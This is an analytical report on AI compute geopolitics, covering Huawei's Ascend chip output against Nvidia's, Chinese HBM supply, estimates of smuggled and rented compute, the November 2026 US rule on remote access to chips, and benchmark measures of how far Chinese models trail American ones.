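In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte, so its total processing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 CXMT's expansion cuts the difference in memory to 11-fold, but Nvidia's newer chips have nine times as much processing power per gigabyte as Huawei's. More Chinese memory would therefore help Huawei a great deal without bringing it close to Nvidia.

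The 1% figure is a low estimate of what China can make for itself, because it leaves out chips with slower memory. In 2026, the 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM together come to about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The 1% figure also measures only processing power. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 if measured by memory bandwidth.

Huawei stays far behind Nvidia even under much more optimistic assumptions. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In a rough scenario for 2030, Chinese factories process 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e. That is 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

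### How earlier forecasts turned out

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 vary widely. The US Commerce Department said no more than 200,000, while Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so its estimate is only partly independent, but the official figure was probably much too low.

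Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with Chris McGuire from autumn 2025. McGuire's own middle estimate, published that December, was a million. Both figures now look low as chip counts.

Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. They also wrote that Huawei could not make a million chips without more foreign HBM. The chips with Chinese memory in Epoch AI's estimate come to 990,000, so this was also right, but narrowly.

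But they expected total production to fall in 2026, and it appears to have nearly doubled. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and Huawei then designed half its output around it. Compute rose less than the number of chips because the 950 is a weaker chip. Patel and colleagues' mix of chips for 2025 implies that Huawei made about 550,000 H100 equivalents that year, so 880,000 in 2026 would be a rise of about 60%.

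Huawei has both delayed chip releases and brought them forward. In September 2026 it moved the 960DT, the successor to the 950DT, from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a report on the company's annual conference by the Chinese business site Caijing. The chip should match the H100's 8-bit processing power, a little over four years after the H100 first shipped.

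Huawei may not have enough memory to make many of these chips, though. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that the 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company is allowed to sell to China. Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves.

A new memory design could eventually help if someone can manufacture it in quantity. Huawei plans to present its own HBM, with twice as many data connections as the current standard, in February 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*).

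### Matching memory to the task

Huawei makes the 950 in two versions, because processing a prompt depends mostly on arithmetic and writing the reply depends mostly on memory speed. The 950PR, for prompts and recommendation systems, has 128 gigabytes of cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. The 950DT, for writing replies and for training, has the same logic dies but faster memory, at 4 terabytes a second.

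This is a sensible use of scarce HBM, and it probably let Huawei finish hundreds of thousands more chips than it otherwise could have. But half of Huawei's 2026 output is poorly suited to training or to writing long replies. An operator also has to keep the two kinds of chip in the right proportion, which changes with what users ask for.

### Larger systems, and the power they use

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Each 910C can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others, less than half the speed of a Blackwell chip. But the system has more processing power and memory than Nvidia's rack, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems.

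Huawei's CloudMatrix systems use more electricity than Nvidia's Blackwell racks for the same computing power. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 megawatts, or 550 kilowatts each. That is 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (H100e), compared with about 0.8 for a Blackwell rack drawing 130 kilowatts. The difference matters less in a country with plenty of electricity.

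Some of the power goes into moving data. Copper cables work only over short distances, so a system that fills many racks needs optical links, with modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. For a 4,096-chip system based on the 960, Huawei (2026) plans to replace 48,000 ordinary modules with 5,500 of a new kind, which would save more than 550 kilowatts, or more than 130 watts per chip.

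Huawei's newer chips also reduce the energy penalty. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, and that the older 910C uses about three times as much. These estimates come from a model of the hardware and cover only text generation, where Huawei's chips do best.

Larger systems are also harder to use well. In CloudMatrix, as in Nvidia's rack, all the chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't offer this for the 8,192 chips of its planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD. It groups them into racks of 64 and then into pods of 1,024, and data travelling between distant chips shares connections that may be congested. Programmers must therefore place tasks that exchange a lot of data on chips that are close together.

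Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Operators can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip holds less of the model. The messages between chips are mostly small, so the speed of each link matters less.

Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well its largest systems work. The machine it showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to 董 (2026) in *华为全联接大会*, and the full version was due by the end of the year. Linking chips together also doesn't increase the total supply of compute. McGuire argues in ChinaTalk that the number of chips Huawei can link matters little if it can make only a few such systems.

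### LogicFolding

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, an approach it calls LogicFolding. Two layers provide up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and some signals can take a short vertical route instead of crossing the die. Huawei hopes to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 without EUV machines. China has some advantages in stacking because it has a large packaging industry and can still import most of the equipment that bonds the layers.

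Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its 2026 model has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. It also reports 41% lower power use and 13% higher peak speed, but at different settings, so a phone can't have both at once.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. If 70% of phone dies work and the factory bonds them without first removing the bad ones, about half the two-layer stacks will work. With 800-square-millimetre AI dies and the same density of defects, only about 1% will. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with around 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other.

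The first Ascend to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, using a denser process. Somala and Bye (2026) took Huawei's faster timetable into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030, in both chip performance and the compute it produces.

### Software, and training on Ascend chips

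Developers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia has been improving since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported complaints about CANN's crashes and poor documentation, and Huawei was sending engineers to large customers to help them move their programs to it. Developers used Western chips to train more than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data.

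In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

The evidence from 2026 is better for Huawei. In June the delivery company Meituan said that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham checked whether this was possible. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. The usual approximation is six calculations per active parameter per token:

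**6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 calculations**

Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests the older 910B or something similar. A 910B can do 376 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. Cunningham assumes that 30% of this went into useful work, the same share as in an earlier Huawei run on about 6,000 chips, and allows for time lost to failures and delays. On these assumptions, the run would have taken about 33 days.

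The claim is therefore plausible and, if true, shows that Chinese developers can train a large model without Nvidia. But the training run used about a tenth of the compute of a recent frontier model, and LongCat performs at the level of smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Chinese chips also don't necessarily use silicon made in China. By Patel and colleagues' count, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, which it used in both the 910B and the 910C.

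It is less clear how much DeepSeek used Ascend chips to train its V4 model, released in April 2026. Reuters reported that the company had used them for some of the training, but nobody has shown that it used them for pre-training, the long first stage that takes most of the compute. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

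Cunningham considers that four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, where one GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips. In training, one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascend chips, although its rated processing power is only about five times the 950DT's. The rest of the training gap comes from inefficient software and from time lost when chips wait for data or break down.

Huawei agrees that waiting is a serious problem. At its 2026 conference it said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in large clusters of ordinary servers. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026) reports a Huawei executive's claim that the company's new systems raise utilisation, the share of rated processing power that does useful work, from 20% to 35% in a cluster of 100,000 chips. That is a gain of 1.75 times, whereas a simulation Huawei presented at the same event gave a gain of 2.75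 times. Neither figure comes from a published training run.

Cunningham also estimates that the final training run for a model like Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot, would take around 49 days on 50,000 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in five days. Fully developing one such model would take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year, equal to a sixth to a third of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

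The software will probably improve as more developers are forced to use it. Huawei has opened much of CANN to outside programmers, who now make up 61% of its contributors, and has added hardware to the 950 that supports the style of programming used on Nvidia's chips. But DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

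Critics argue that the export controls backfire. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls began. The critics say that cutting off Nvidia handed its customers to Huawei and gave Beijing a reason to pay for a complete domestic supply chain.

Several developments since 2022 fit this account. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment went from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion. Ascend production rose from about 507,000 chips in 2024 to perhaps 1.5 million in 2026. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic suppliers will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year, and reports that China's AI sector has sped up work on its own supply chain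 despite the restrictions.

But China was trying to build this industry long before October 2022. Its national chip investment fund dates from 2014, and its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip in 2018 and began work in 2019 on the technology that links its large systems. American restrictions on Huawei itself also began in 2019, so its later decisions don't clearly show what it would have done without any controls.

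The growth in output is also weaker evidence of what Chinese industry can make than it seems. Until 2025, much of it relied on logic dies made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, which Huawei stockpiled or obtained despite US export controls. The 950PR is better evidence for the critics, because Huawei can make it in large numbers with Chinese logic and memory.

American and Chinese policy together created Huawei's protected market. In 2026 Washington was willing to sell China hundreds of thousands of H200s, but Beijing kept most of them out. Beijing might well have favoured Huawei even without the controls, as it has favoured domestic firms in other industries.

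Settling the question would require knowing how many chips Huawei would have made with free access to foreign factories, equipment and memory, and how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies would have bought. Only indirect evidence is available. In 2019 Huawei designed an Ascend chip, manufactured by TSMC, that on paper had about twice the processing power of Nvidia's best chip, the V100. The next year the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei's current chip has about a seventh of the 4-bit processing power of Nvidia's B300. This history suggests that Huawei fell behind more because of manufacturing than design.

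Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had had enough memory. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, more than four times its likely output. The estimate oversimplifies a world without export controls, because it includes factories that China built partly in response to the controls, and because Chinese companies with free access to Nvidia's chips would have wanted fewer Ascends. But those companies would have had Nvidia's chips instead, so China's total compute, which is what matters for the AI gap, would very likely have been larger without the controls, whether the chips came from Huawei or Nvidia.

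The objection is stronger against some controls than others. A ban on selling finished chips does give Huawei customers, but at present Huawei can't meet demand even in China, and it has put off selling its AI chips abroad for that reason, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Extra demand may raise Huawei's prices and pay for future factories, but it can't increase the supply of memory this year. The controls on equipment and HBM restrict production directly, and they are the main reason Huawei can't take full advantage of Nvidia's absence.

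The United States could still lose its advantage later because of the controls. If Chinese firms develop working EUV machines and make competitive HBM because they had no alternative, Washington will have lost both a market and a means of pressure. But the controls will have left China with more compute only if its production exceeds what it would have made and imported without them, by enough to make up for the years of shortage. On Epoch AI's projections, this is unlikely before 2030.

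## Smuggled chips and rented servers: how much computing power China has

Chinese companies use far more compute than Huawei can supply. They also use foreign chips, some bought legally and some smuggled in, and rent servers abroad. At the end of 2025 they had access to roughly 3 million H100e, about a third of it rented.

### Four sources of compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source separately and adds up the results:

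| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 900,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 190,000 to 1.3 million |
| Servers rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and their accounts show roughly what they sold to China. Nearly half of the legally imported compute comes from 1.5 million H20s, and another quarter from the H800s that Nvidia sold before the October 2023 rules. The H200s arrived in the second half of 2026, too late to be counted.

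Huawei made about 700,000 of the 900,000 H100e in Chinese chips. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, made about 70,000, and Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several smaller designers made the rest. These figures are based on the chips' rated specifications, and ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies must need to train their models and run them for users. This estimate also came to about 2.8 million H100e. The two writers worked independently, so the agreement is encouraging, but the errors in both estimates are so large that some of it must be luck.

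An official Chinese figure provides another rough check on ChinaTalk's estimates, which add up to 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which fits the estimates fairly well, but if it is for 8-bit operations, it equals only 800,000.

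### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling. Its median is 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, about as much compute as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the amount of smuggling twice, once from evidence about exports and once from evidence about the Chinese black market.

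The export cases it collected from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025 come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that compute. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. In the other, press reports say that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Both cases are accusations. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

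Epoch AI marked this total down because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly places only $510 million of servers there. Epoch AI then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e. Without the markdown, dividing 282,000 by a quarter would have given 1.1 million.

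Epoch AI estimated black-market sales by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumed that a typical seller sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, then added a margin for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 H100 equivalents.

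The final estimate combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the export evidence because its quantities are better documented. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the black-market figure, because a few very high values in both distributions raise the average.

The weakest input is the detection rate. Epoch AI based its central figure partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considered rates from 10% to 80% possible. The low end of its final range, 290,000 H100e, is about the amount alleged publicly, so it could be right only if investigators and reporters had already uncovered almost all the smuggling. The true figure is very probably higher, because the largest cases came to light only recently.

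Other estimates are similar, but they provide less confirmation than they seem to because they rely partly on the same source. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk adopted that number for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its black-market model from CNAS. A single new case can also change an estimate considerably. After the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

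Every estimate shows that smuggling grew. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Their combined computing power grew faster, tripling from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents, because smugglers moved on to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. It is less certain how useful these chips are for training large models, because Nvidia will not service them and a big cluster needs constant repairs.

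Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of the computing power inside China. Their share drops to about a fifth when servers rented abroad are included in the total.

### The discrepancy in Malaysian trade

Trade records can provide evidence of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import of about the same value. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

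Smuggling would produce this pattern. Someone breaking American rules has a reason to hide the destination when the goods leave Malaysia, but the buyer has much less to hide because selling these chips is legal in China.

At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Adding this to Epoch AI's 660,000 could count the same chips twice. Customs records also disagree for reasons other than smuggling. If a server travels through Hong Kong, Malaysia may list Hong Kong as its destination while China lists Malaysia as its origin. The discrepancy makes it more likely that smuggling through Malaysia ran into billions of dollars, but does not prove it.

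Records of individual shipments cover far smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in the six months to January 2026. These cases confirm that the trade exists and reaches public institutions, but they are little help in estimating its size.

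### What renting abroad does for ByteDance

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent the chips it could not import. The chips stayed in a country such as Malaysia, and only the results went to China. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

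Buying chips for use abroad was harder. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply restricted chips to any company with headquarters in China, including its foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, after the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Data centres already operating in good faith could keep using their chips (Holland & Knight, 2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, therefore needed a licence to buy Blackwell chips for its own site in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a non-Chinese company.

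This let ByteDance use Nvidia's newest chips, with Nvidia's software and support, without needing Beijing's permission to import them. Neither Huawei nor the H200 licences could provide all of this. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's rental estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. The estimate also covers projects by Tencent and Alibaba across Southeast Asia.

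During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, so it hardly matters if the servers are abroad and the engineers are in Beijing. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented servers for large training runs, but its reason, the delay in sending data over long distances, is therefore unconvincing. In March 2025, one group of Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives and planned to bring the finished models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2025). Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a greater obstacle than distance.

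The rental figure is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk estimated it from a few clusters of known size, tender documents, press reports and a multiplier for undiscovered sites. The large American cloud companies declined to say how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

Rented servers also run on other countries' electricity. However fast China builds power stations, they add nothing to this third of its compute.

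### Why published shares range from 5% to 15%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to customers in mainland China, but not smuggled chips or servers rented abroad. Epoch AI also estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. This estimate uses customs and production data to measure where chips are rather than who owns them, and it includes all the chips that China makes for itself.

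By ChinaTalk's figures, legal imports and Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world total of 20 million that it uses. Smaller Chinese designers add 200,000 and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling adds 660,000, which brings the total inside China to 2.0 million, or 10%. Including another 1.03 million rented H100e, China can use about 3.05 million, or 15%. Each share would be about a sixth larger if measured against Epoch AI's figure of 17.1 million for the world's stock.

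The American lead depends just as much on what one counts:

| What the figure counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, end of 2025 | Over 70% (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone) | Just over 5% | About 14 to 1 |
| Chips located in the country, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |
| Chips used, wherever they are | At most 85% | About 15% | At most 6 to 1 |

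The ratio for chips used is the best guide to what Chinese developers could train in 2025, but it is an upper limit because companies in other countries use some of the remaining 85%. The ratio by location matters more for the offset argument, because only chips inside China can run on Chinese electricity. A ratio of 7 to 1 corresponds to a lag of 1.6 to 2.1 years if compute grows 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

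These shares go out of date quickly. A rough projection for the end of 2026 starts with the 2.0 million H100e inside China a year earlier. Chinese designers probably added about 1.1 million, and H200 imports added less than 100,000. Smuggling may have added between almost nothing and 480,000, the previous year's figure. China's total would then be 3.2 to 3.7 million. At the same growth rates, the world's stock would rise from 17.1 million to between 43 and 56 million, and China's share would fall to between 6 and 9%. If the United States still has 72%, its lead over China, measured by where the chips are located, would grow to between 8 to 1 and 13 to 1.

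The projection leaves out the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. If Beijing let them in, China's total would rise by between a sixth and a fifth.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to rented compute with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

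The rule applies to data centres that serve companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. Anyone who supplies restricted chips to such a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide these companies with more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers access through a middleman and data centres that take on Chinese customers after their chips have arrived.

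The threshold of 12 million TPP is low, equal to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, and the B200s would fit into five of Nvidia's standard racks. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings. Replacing all of China's rented compute with sites below the threshold would take about 1,350 separate data centres.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue serving those companies without one, they "face future export restrictions". This gives operators a strong reason to comply if they plan to buy more American chips, but less reason if they already have all they want.

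The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but the rule on Chinese customers still applies to it.

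Two provisions could soften the rule's effect. BIS will review applications to serve Chinese companies case by case, so it may approve some of them. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance's apps depend on such systems. The chips that run them can often train language models too, so BIS will have to find out how ByteDance uses the chips.

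If China lost all its rented servers at once, its compute would fall by about a third. At the growth rates used above, this would set China back by four to six months. The loss would be greater for companies that rely heavily on foreign servers, and for training runs that need Nvidia's newest chips.

### Reactions to the rule

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the rule showed that America was "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes". Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expected it to affect China much more than adding a single company to the trade blacklist would, AsiaOne reported. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department declined to blacklist Megaspeed when four other agencies wanted to.

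The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, that the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

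The dispute affected how the government presented the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text and ordered its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before with a BIS rule. BIS will still have to decide on the licences and catch violations.

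Lawyers also expect disputes over whether earlier rentals were legal. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements on this "significant but contestable". Those statements matter to operators who relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014.

Singapore's government said it was studying the details of the rule (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). It also said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Malaysia had announced on 12 November, before the rule came out, that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected demand for AI compute to fall across Southeast Asia, with Malaysia suffering most (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국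 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*).

The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, also expects the region's lenders to lose money. Chinese companies dominate the region's server rental market, and the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Operators there will need licences to keep their Chinese customers, or will have to replace them.

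## The gap between Chinese and American models, and how much the controls explain

The United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China. At recent growth rates, that would put China 1.9 to 2.5 years behind. But on most broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were only three to eight months behind the best American ones.

As of early December 2026, the leading American models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The leading Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Moonshot's rivals DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish their weights, while the three American companies keep theirs private and sell access to the models.

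### How researchers measure the gap

A benchmark test can distinguish between models for only a year or two, because earlier models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them correctly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, therefore call it a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks.

Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the lag varying between four and 14 months. The index combines more than 50 benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school exams that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A good result on a hard benchmark counts for more, and the models need not all have taken the same benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet,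 from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a similar method. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on software engineering, hacking, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. V4 matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

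Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

The testing company Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in late October 2026, adding real software projects, research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the new version, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon score 62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Qi (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that a Kimi model that ranked fourth in the world on the old version fell to twelfth on the new one.

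The company's Progress Index keeps the same scale over time, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to measure lags in days. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. This method tends to give a short lag because it counts from the first American model to match or beat the Chinese score, even if that model scored much higher.

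Arena, a website, instead asks people which of two anonymous answers they prefer and turns their votes into chess-style ratings. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), the gap in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index was 2.7%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

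| Measure | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since 2023 | The best at each date | 7 months on average |
| CAISI's tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI's tests, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Progress Index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Intelligence Index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 points against 65 |
| Arena votes in Stanford's 2026 report | The best at the time | 2.7% |

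### Why user votes show a smaller gap than hard tests

Percentages mean little on Arena's scale because its zero is arbitrary, which is partly why a gap of 2.7% sounds tiny. The best models have ratings near 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. Under the chess rating formula, a player 40 points ahead wins 1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) of games, or 56%.

The American model could win 56% of the votes and still have a large lead on hard problems, because most people ask chatbots things that any good model can answer. If voters split evenly on four prompts out of five and the American model won 80% of the votes on the fifth, it would win 56% overall (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%). Voters also reward tone and layout, and they can't easily check whether a long proof or program is correct.

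CAISI's results for individual tests show the same pattern:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 78% |
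| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

Both models are close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't show how far apart they are. Developers can also train their models for well-known public tests, on purpose or by accident, but not for questions they have never seen. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so its estimate of eight months is more believable.

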